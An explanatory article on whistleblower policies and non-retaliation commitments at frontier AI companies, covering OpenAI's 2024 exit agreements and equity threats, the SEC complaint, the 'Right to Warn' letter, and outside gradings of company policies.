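# Internal whistleblower policies and non-retaliation commitments at frontier AI companies

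## What an internal whistleblower policy is and why AI companies have them

An internal whistleblower policy is a company's written procedure for staff to report wrongdoing or danger at work. It usually lists the people and hotlines that take reports and describes what happens next. It also contains a non-retaliation commitment, a promise that the company will not dismiss, demote, isolate or otherwise punish someone for raising a concern. Among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, OpenAI was the first to publish its policy, in October 2024, and Anthropic later published its own. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs as of January 2026.

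Companies in every industry have reasons to want such a channel. *Protecting Whistleblowers by Contract* (Moberly, 2008) cites a fraud examiners' report in which tips uncovered more corporate fraud than any other source, and employees supplied almost two-thirds of those tips. Internal reports also give management a chance to fix a problem before a regulator hears of it. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq changed their rules to require every listed company to publish a code of conduct that protects staff who report misconduct.

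AI companies also have these policies because outsiders can see little of what they do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that most public information about developers' practices comes from what the developers chose to release. It cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored on average 47 per cent for openness about their models' risks and 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce those risks. An employee may be the only person able to report that a team skipped a safety test. In 2024 a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements made the treatment of such employees a public issue. The agreements threatened the equity of departing staff who would not promise to refrain from criticising the company.

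### The path of a report

ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), an international guideline for organisations of any kind, divides handling a report into four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. Decisions made at each step can harm the reporter. Suppose an engineer believes that her company released a model before finishing the tests its own safety rules require.

She can tell her manager, the human resources department, a compliance officer or the legal team. She can also use a hotline, often run by an outside firm, which may let her answer follow-up questions anonymously. Her manager may have approved the release, so a channel that goes only through managers is of little use to her. Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards*, a vendor's summary of the guideline, recommends at least one route to an authority outside the normal management hierarchy.

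Someone then triages the report, deciding whether the policy covers it, how urgent it is and which team should handle it. A complaint about model testing is harder to recognise than one about harassment or theft, because it can look like an ordinary technical disagreement. A compliance officer who mistakes it for one may send it back to the team that skipped the tests.

Choosing who investigates is harder still. Legal departments often do this work, but their lawyers owe their duty to the company. For that reason the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group that AIWI quotes, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by legal departments. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes sending such reports to an internal audit team instead. This team checks how well a company manages its risks, is independent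 of senior management and answers directly to the board of directors. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture such a team and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices. The second limit matters in AI because the people best able to judge a test may be the people who built the model.

The investigator then gathers documents, interviews staff and decides whether the evidence supports the report, contradicts it or is inconclusive. Management may rerun the tests, discipline someone, change a procedure or leave things as they are. In a well-designed channel, the company acknowledges the report when it arrives, gives the engineer updates, tells her the outcome and lets her appeal. This feedback affects whether employees use the channel. In a 2007 survey that Moberly cites, 36 per cent of employees had kept quiet about misconduct they witnessed because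 they feared retaliation, but the most common reason for silence was doubt that anyone would fix the problem.

Finally, the board may hear about the case, either in a separate report or as a line in a periodic summary. The board matters because it has authority over the chief executive. US law already requires listed companies to give staff a way to bring accounting complaints to the board, though Moberly found that nobody monitored whether these channels worked.

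### At-will employment and the force of a promise

The engineer's report may anger people who decide whether she keeps her job. US employment is usually at will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. In California, home to many of the leading AI companies, a job with no fixed term "may be terminated at the will of either party" under the Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024). A dismissed whistleblower therefore has to find an exception in a statute that forbids retaliation, the courts' rule against dismissals that violate public policy, or a contract.

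To enforce a company's own promise not to retaliate, an employee would have to show that it counts as a contract, or something close to one, and judges have often declined to treat it that way. David Lillie was an engineer at ManTech, a contractor that supplied staff to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. By his account, he reported that the laboratory had let him use another contractor's restricted files, and ManTech then furloughed him and ended his employment. ManTech's code of conduct promised to protect anyone who made a good-faith report from "any type of retaliatory action", but it also included a disclaimer, headed "No Rights Created", that the code gave employees no rights. In *David Lillie v. ManTech Int'l. Corp. et al* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed his contract claims because of that disclaimer, with leave to amend them. His claims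 under three whistleblower statutes went ahead.

Other courts have been more generous to employees. Christine Leyden, a senior officer at a body that accredits health plans, lost her job after she objected to board members' conduct, including a request for confidential data about other companies. Her employer had a whistleblower policy with a no-retaliation clause and, in a separate handbook, a disclaimer. In *Leyden v. American Accreditation Healthcare Commission* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the disclaimer was "rationally at odds" with the policy and would make it meaningless. The ruling let her claim proceed but did not decide whether she was right. *Does the breach of an anti-retaliation policy in a Code of Ethics*, a commentary by the law firm Zuckerman Law, reports that a federal court in New York rejected the same reasoning a year later, in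 a case where the code itself stated that it was not a contract.

Moberly found three recurrent obstacles in the case law: the promise must be specific, the employee must have relied on it, and the employer must not have disclaimed it. It is hard to predict whether a court will find a promise specific enough. One federal court in Colorado enforced a guideline that told employees to report violations "without fear of reprisal". Another had earlier held that Delta Air Lines gave only a vague assurance when it said it would not discipline an employee solely for disclosing wrongdoing. On reliance, the Washington Supreme Court required proof that the employee knew of the specific promise, so someone who never read the policy might be unable to sue on it.

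Moberly nonetheless thought these promises worth enforcing, because they often protect more kinds of report than statutes do. *Whistleblowing in the Compliance Era* (Boles, Eisenstadt and Pacella, 2020) argues that an ordinary contract claim is unworkable and that courts should instead use promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can hold someone to a promise on which another person reasonably relied, even without a contract. For an employee deciding today whether to speak, the cautious reading is AIWI's, that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and no employment contract takes that right away. A promise without legal force can still do some good, since a company may discipline a manager who breaks it, but the company then decides whether the promise was kept.

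AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that using the company's own channel does not guarantee safety. The figure does not by itself show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, because it depends on how many people report internally.

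### Protected disclosures and lawful dangers

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. In 2008 Moberly counted more than thirty federal statutes that protected private-sector whistleblowers, each covering a narrow subject such as mine safety, nuclear energy, airlines or unsafe shipping containers. An employee who reports a real danger in an industry that these statutes don't mention may not be protected by any of them.

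Protection can also depend on what the reporter believed. Many company codes protect anyone who reports in good faith, which ordinarily means honestly, even if mistakenly. Many federal statutes also require a belief that a reasonable person could share. In Moberly's study of claims under the main federal law on corporate fraud, 14.5 per cent of whistleblowers lost because a judge found their belief that something illegal had happened objectively unreasonable. Some AI company policies, however, define good faith as a reasonable belief.

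The larger difficulty for AI is that most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may clearly pose a risk and still be legal.

The policy in that example is a safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and guarding against them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks typically describe dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and commit the developer to stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has or nearly has such an ability. The developer writes the rules and can change them. Breaking one violates company policy,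 but it is unlawful only if something else makes the rule binding, such as a contract or a statute like California's frontier AI law.

The same gap exists in older industries. Boles and colleagues describe commercial bribery, in which one business secretly pays another's employee for favourable treatment. Many companies forbid it and want staff to report it, but no comprehensive federal law prohibits it, and eleven states had no general ban when Boles and colleagues wrote. An employee who follows company policy and reports such a bribe may have no legal protection. They add that employees often cannot tell company policy from law, because companies present their codes as though they were law.

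Breaking company rules can also be unlawful if the company falsely claims to follow them. Lillie's claim under the law on fraud against the government survived because he could argue that ManTech had falsely certified its compliance with contract rules. By the same logic, a statute might cover an AI company's breach of its safety framework if the company told investors or a government customer that it followed the framework, knowing that it did not. The engineer would still have to establish what the company had told them, and she may not have access to that information in her job.

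A legislature could close the gap by protecting good-faith reports of danger whether or not anyone broke a law, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider it. They caution that wider protection may require developers to build more reporting channels, and that badly designed channels could expose trade secrets or information that could help someone compromise security.

### Pay in equity

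An AI company employee who is fired in retaliation for reporting a concern can lose equity as well as her salary. These companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units, which employees earn gradually through a process called vesting. Under a common schedule, an employee granted 4,000 shares receives 1,000 after the first year and the rest in instalments over the next three. If she is fired after two years, she keeps the 2,000 vested shares and forfeits the other 2,000.

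Even vested shares are hard to sell at a private company, because there is no public market and the company can usually restrict private sales. Staff often have to wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy shares at a set price during a limited period. The company generally decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. A former employee with valuable shares can therefore depend for years on the goodwill of the employer she criticised. Her equity agreement may also let the company cancel her shares or buy them back, which is why AIWI tells insiders to check for such terms before they report anything.

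The sums are large enough to affect what people are willing to say. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though the amounts differ widely between early and recent hires.

A stock market listing gives a company less control over when employees can sell their shares. Anthropic (2026) closed its public offering on 20 November, at $83 a share, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Shareholders in a listed company can sell on the exchange without waiting for a tender offer, although restrictions may last for a time. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported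 that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. Listing on Nasdaq also brings Anthropic under the exchange's rule on codes of conduct. A listing does not protect unvested shares, which a dismissed employee still loses, or by itself remove a cancellation clause from an agreement she has already signed.

### Three questions for every policy and law

Policies and statutes differ so much in form that comparing them requires asking the same questions of each. Who and what does the protection cover? How independent of management are the people who handle reports? Does the protection extend to the reporter's equity?

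A protection's coverage is who it protects, what they can report, and whom they can report it to. It may protect only employees, or also contractors and former staff. It may apply only to reports of lawbreaking, or also to reports of safety framework breaches and dangers that no rule mentions. Coverage also depends on what the reporter must believe about the problem, and on whether she is still protected if she goes to a regulator or a journalist instead of her manager.

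Independence means that the people who handle a report are separate from the executives whose decisions the whistleblower may be criticising. It depends on who receives the report, who appoints the investigator, who can dismiss them, and whether the findings can reach the board without the chief executive's consent.

Equity protection is an enforceable ban on using a person's shares to punish her for making a report. Full protection would prevent the company from cancelling her vested shares, buying them back against her will or excluding her from a tender offer. It would also compensate her for unvested shares she lost through a retaliatory dismissal, and it would have to bind the company after she leaves.

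## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and warned them that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. The practice became public on 17 May, when the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which described an exit agreement that barred former staff from even mentioning it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, had resigned that week, and former colleagues would not discuss why. On 22 May, Vox published a second story, based on hundreds of pages of leaked company documents.

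### What departing staff had to sign

The agreement contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade the person signing to criticise OpenAI, and a confidentiality agreement, which forbade them to reveal company information. An engineer bound only by confidentiality can say publicly that she thinks OpenAI is careless, as long as she does not reveal what she saw at work, but a non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism based entirely on public information.

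Piper reported that under the confidentiality terms, a former employee who acknowledged that the agreement existed would violate it.

### How the clauses worked together

OpenAI paid its staff partly in Profit Participation Units, a share-like claim on its profits, and many employees earned more from these units than from their salaries. They could sell the units only in a tender offer that OpenAI hosted. When they joined, employees agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims against an employer, so new staff had no reason to expect a ban on criticism.

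OpenAI sent departing employees a release that included the ban. A contract normally requires each side to give something, but according to the documents Vox obtained, OpenAI gave only the equity that the employee had already earned.

The company also pressed departing employees to decide quickly. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the terms employees accepted on joining allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, a commentary on the leaked documents, notes that OpenAI extended the deadline when people challenged it, but most of those who left had signed without objecting.

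After one man refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This threat was almost as serious, and it allowed OpenAI to say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

OpenAI's authority for these threats came from the incorporation documents of the entity that managed employee equity. The documents gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and let it choose who could sell in a tender offer. The power over dismissed employees was especially dangerous for whistleblowers, because OpenAI could have fired someone for raising a concern and then taken equity she had already earned.

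CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) identified the entity as Aestas and reported that its documents also allowed OpenAI to buy out a former employee's units at "fair market value" at any time. Former staff told CNBC that whenever they received units, they had to declare to the US tax authority that the fair market value was $0. They asked OpenAI whether it could therefore take their units for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

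Secrecy kept the arrangement going, since people who had signed could not warn colleagues still at the company. It also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether a former employee was content or bound to silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, listed former employees who might have signed, and counted at least 12 who now worked on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations. Some of them were in a position to judge OpenAI on the public's behalf. The clause may have influenced them less than their roles suggest. One former employee who had moved to METR, which evaluates AI models, replied that fear of financial penalties had never affected any decision, and that the clause had not seemed to cover reasonable criticism.

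### Kokotajlo's refusal

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans). Press accounts later put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion on *simeon_c's Shortform*, Kokotajlo estimated it at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would say and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it.

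Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but could not support it with internal information. He may also have lost less than he expected. A later commenter in the same discussion wrote that press coverage had pushed OpenAI to return his units. OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which could be true if it had never formally cancelled the units he believed he had given up.

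It is doubtful whether a court would have enforced the agreement against him or anyone else. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post, argued that contract law does not generally let one side add surprise terms without offering something new in exchange. Its author had not seen the contracts or researched California law, but the former employee at METR reported receiving similar legal advice. Even after defeating the agreement in court, a former employee would have needed a place in a tender offer to sell any equity.

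Lawyers disagreed about how far OpenAI had departed from normal practice. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A lawyer who drafts employment agreements told Mowshowitz that staff who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but objected to the seven-day deadline and to turning a release of legal claims into a lifelong ban on criticism.

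### The apology and the dispute over who knew

After Piper's story appeared, OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that the exit documents should never have contained a provision about cancelling it, and that he had not known the provision was there. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

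The leaked documents made these accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a separation letter with the 60-day threat, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement. The executives may not have read every clause, but Vox asked how the terms could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge and received no direct answer. Mowshowitz points to documents with similar terms that Lightcap signed as late as 29 April 2024, which suggests that OpenAI kept using such terms after its team had, by Kwon's account, found the problem.

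In April 2025, former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's departure from its non-profit mission. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices, as Fortune (2025) reported. This is the testimony of one former researcher, who had since joined Anthropic, a competitor.

### The release of former staff

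On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees in a memo, also shared with current staff, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement (CNBC, 2024). The company also announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees.

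OpenAI's emails to former employees varied in wording. Some said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is weaker than a release because a company can change its intentions. Others, including one to a person who had left before the equity terms existed, explicitly released the recipient from the non-disparagement clause. The former employee at METR questioned the legal status of such an email, since the original agreement required both parties to sign any change. Another former employee noticed that his release did not lift the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he had to ask OpenAI for permission to announce the release, which OpenAI gave.

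Even so, there is good evidence that the release was broad. Piper wrote in the same LessWrong discussion that about half a dozen former employees who had been sources before the release later confirmed that OpenAI had freed them, and that many others had since confirmed the same. The exceptions she knew of were people with mutual agreements, including Sutskever and probably the OpenAI veterans who led Anthropic. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but could get a release by writing to human resources.

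### Promises about tender offers

The May memo did not address tender offers, which worried former staff almost as much as cancellation. CNBC reported that in at least two earlier offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity, while former employees could sell only $2 million, usually months later. People who had joined competitors could not take part in the official offer and had to sell in separate transactions. OpenAI said this was because the law required it to give all sellers in an offer the same information, including confidential financial data. One former employee wrote to the company in late May to ask whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances", and had received no answer by 11 June.

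OpenAI changed its rules later that month. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes a document, shared through the company's equity software, in which OpenAI promised current and former staff the same sales limit and opened the official offers to people who worked for competitors. It also promised not to enforce any term that forced people to sell their units back at fair market value, and to revise its documents accordingly. Current employees would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

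These were real concessions, but they did not include a promise never to exclude critics from tender offers. In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, five senators asked OpenAI to remove any terms it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns publicly, for example by excluding them from tender offers. In its reply of 31 July, OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity but did not answer the question about tender offers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), the company again made an exception for mutual agreements in its non-disparagement pledge. On 1 August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had in May voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, which goes further than a promise not to use them.

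OpenAI kept considerable control over whether and when former employees could sell their equity. It decided when to hold a tender offer, and had told staff only that it would try to hold one about once a year. Its exit papers had limited participation to people who complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", and CNBC reported no promise to drop that condition.

Confidentiality obligations also remained. The former employee at METR thought that these obligations and informal pressures, such as the fear of making life harder for colleagues, discouraged safety criticism more than the non-disparagement clause had. In June, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter asking for wider freedom to warn the public.

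### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

A separate challenge concerned reports to the government. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers told the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had already filed, with the agreements attached. The letter became public on 13 July, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* credits The Washington Post with the first report.

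The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), prohibits companies from impeding people who want to communicate with the SEC about possible securities violations. The rule applies to both private and listed companies. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, also saw potential violations of the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

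The letter made four allegations, which Warren and Trahan (2024), a Democratic senator and a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, quoted when they wrote to Altman in August:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
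- Employees had to keep agreements secret that themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to waive the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowing.

Requiring employees to get the company's consent before reporting is harmful even if the company always agrees, because asking for permission identifies the employee as a whistleblower. The waiver of whistleblower awards matters because the SEC can pay people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action, and an award may be the only compensation available to someone who stands to lose her equity by reporting.

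OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clauses by the time the letter became public, but judging by the SEC's past practice, that might not protect it from a penalty. In 2015, in its first case over such an agreement, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact employees who had signed. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality terms it had imposed on clients. The whistleblowers' lawyers cited both cases and argued that a penalty against OpenAI would warn the rest of the AI industry.

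Even a successful complaint would have had limited reach, because Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. It does not protect an employee who takes a safety concern to a journalist.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded in July that the company had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. According to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), spokesperson Liz Bourgeois later told reporters that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency. Neither statement addressed the alleged waiver of awards.

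Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked OpenAI on 1 August for its revised agreements, for records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and for details of any SEC investigations. His office told The Washington Post that OpenAI had not yet supplied the employment documents the office had requested in July. Two other members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, asked which text would govern if an employment agreement conflicted with the employee handbook, which OpenAI said permitted reports to government agencies. The answer would determine whether an employee whose contract still required consent could rely on the handbook. No public outcome of the SEC complaint is known.

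### The equity terms since 2024

Later tender offers suggest that OpenAI kept its promise to let former staff sell. Fortune (2024) reported in December that a new offer followed the looser rules and might allow Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his senior colleagues to sell any OpenAI shares they still held. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a much larger sale of about $6.6 billion in equity. More than 600 current and former employees took part, and about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), from Augment, a commercial newsletter on private-company shares. These figures do not show how many of the sellers had left, or whether OpenAI turned away anyone who had criticised it.

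Former employees could still be unable to sell their equity. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested OpenAI equity, which was locked up and made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

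## The "Right to Warn" letter and the outside gradings of company policies

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

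The signatories argued that AI companies have only weak duties to tell governments what they know about their systems' risks, and none to tell civil society. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But under broad confidentiality agreements, employees can raise concerns only with the companies that may be causing the problem. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because many of the risks that worried them came from activities that were still legal. They also doubted that companies' own governance structures would suffice, because companies have financial incentives to avoid oversight.

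### The four principles

The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
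3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise these concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

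The first principle goes further than OpenAI's May 2024 promise not to cancel vested units. It also rules out excluding a critic from a tender offer, because that would hinder a vested benefit even if she kept all her units. The principle does not mention unvested equity.

The important word in the second is "verifiably", because an employee who suspects the company of hiding something has little reason to rely on its promise not to trace an anonymous report. The signatories did not specify a technology or name the independent organisation.

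### Going public as a last resort

The fourth principle is the most contested, because it would protect people who break their confidentiality agreements. Under the third principle, an engineer could say publicly that her company's safety testing worries her, as long as she didn't reveal trade secrets. Under the fourth, she could also disclose a confidential test report as evidence if her earlier attempts to raise the problem had failed.

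The signatories accepted limits on employees' freedom to go public. They agreed that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Where no such route exists, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. A company could therefore reduce its exposure to leaks by creating an adequate route.

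The letter does not specify who decides that a process has failed, set a deadline or define an adequate process. If the board hears an engineer's concern, takes advice and rejects it, she may believe the process failed while the company believes it worked. A later survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, listed more specific conditions for protecting disclosures outside the company. They include an imminent risk of serious harm, a reasonable fear of retaliation, the involvement of management or the board, and a missed investigation deadline. Anyone can check whether a company missed a deadline, but the other three conditions still require judgement.

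Companies object mainly that public disclosure would expose confidential information. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, executives fear that strong protections would make their companies unmanageable or let staff freely release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* describes lobbying by several AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, against legislation that included protections for whistleblowers. The companies argued that trade secrets could leak as a result. However, Anthropic openly supported California's 2025 AI law, which contains whistleblower protections.

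The objection is stronger when a disclosure could create a security risk. A report on whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous details, and a description of a safeguard may help someone defeat it. A company cannot recall such a document once a newspaper has printed it, even if the employee was mistaken about the risk.

These are good reasons to restrict what an employee publishes, but much weaker reasons to restrict confidential reports to a regulator, and hardly reasons at all to restrict criticism that reveals nothing secret. They also don't address the signatories' main problem, which is that a regulator may have no power to act on a danger that breaks no law, and then only the public may be able to put pressure on the company.

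Employees rarely go to the press first. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try an official channel, and approach the media only when both have failed. Similarly, about three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisations, according to a 2021 report that AIWI cites. This figure covers only people whose reports succeeded, so it may not describe whistleblowers in general.

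### The campaign to publish policies

A year after the letter, outsiders still could not judge most companies against its principles, because OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its policy. In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign to change this. The launch post, *Call on AI Companies* (2025), lists 24 organisations and 11 individuals as supporters, including Transparency International, the National Whistleblower Center, Kokotajlo and Russell.

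The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, sets out three levels of transparency:

- Level 0 is minimal disclosure. The company states that it has a policy, makes a general promise not to retaliate and gives a contact address or hotline.
- Level 1 is policy transparency. The company publishes the whole policy, including who and what it covers, how investigations work, how long they take, how to appeal and what keeps the investigators independent. It also states whether the policy creates rights that an individual can enforce.
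- Level 2 is effectiveness transparency. The company publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports it received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, whistleblowers' satisfaction and the share who left after reporting.

AIWI asks every AI company to reach at least Level 1. Of the six companies in its table, it puts OpenAI at Level 1 and the other five at Level 0. Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy but keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal, so it meets Level 1 only in part.

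AIWI stresses that the levels measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 1 with a poor policy, or Level 2 by publishing figures that showed widespread retaliation. AIWI also treats the items under each level as examples rather than strict requirements. It credits OpenAI with Level 1 even though AIWI's own review in January 2026 found that OpenAI's policy did not establish whether employees could enforce its promises.

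AIWI judges the content of a policy against outside standards, including the best practice principles for internal whistleblowing systems from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. It based its review of OpenAI's 2024 policy on these principles and the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive. The review examined whether the legal department controlled the reporting channel, whether the board oversaw it, whether anyone monitored its performance and whether people who reported concerns were guaranteed a reply. It also considered how clearly the policy defined its scope, how it protected identities and whether its promises were enforceable.

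AIWI's main argument for publication is that employees don't know or trust the channels they already have. Many of the current and former staff of frontier developers it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, so these accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

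Other industries provide some evidence that publication is practical. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also cites research on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, in which more reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. Well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer legal problems, so this does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits, but it suggests that a company should not be embarrassed to publish a high number.

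The trade secrets objection is weak here, because a whistleblowing policy describes procedures and contains no technical information. Even so, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer about the letter but declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### How the AI Safety Index grades a policy

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the content of policies as well as their openness. Published in July 2026, it assesses nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. It replaces an edition announced on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The institute gathered the evidence for that edition before Anthropic had published any policy and before OpenAI issued its revised one, which OpenAI (2026) dates to 12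 January.

The institute draws on public documents and a survey that it sends to the companies. In 2026, 16 of the survey's 35 questions concerned whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the survey, although Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions. With support from AIWI, the institute then scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It took most of them from the ISO guideline on whistleblowing, guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU directive, and added some specific to AI. They fall into five groups:

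- Eight criteria on channels and coverage include who the policy protects, whether an outside firm runs a hotline, whether anonymous reporters can exchange messages with investigators, and whether complaints about executives have a separate route.
- Seven on protection include confidentiality, a list of forbidden kinds of retaliation, exceptions to non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements, and protection for responsible disclosure to the media.
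- Five on investigation include an impartial recipient, an acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months, technical expertise and a right of appeal.
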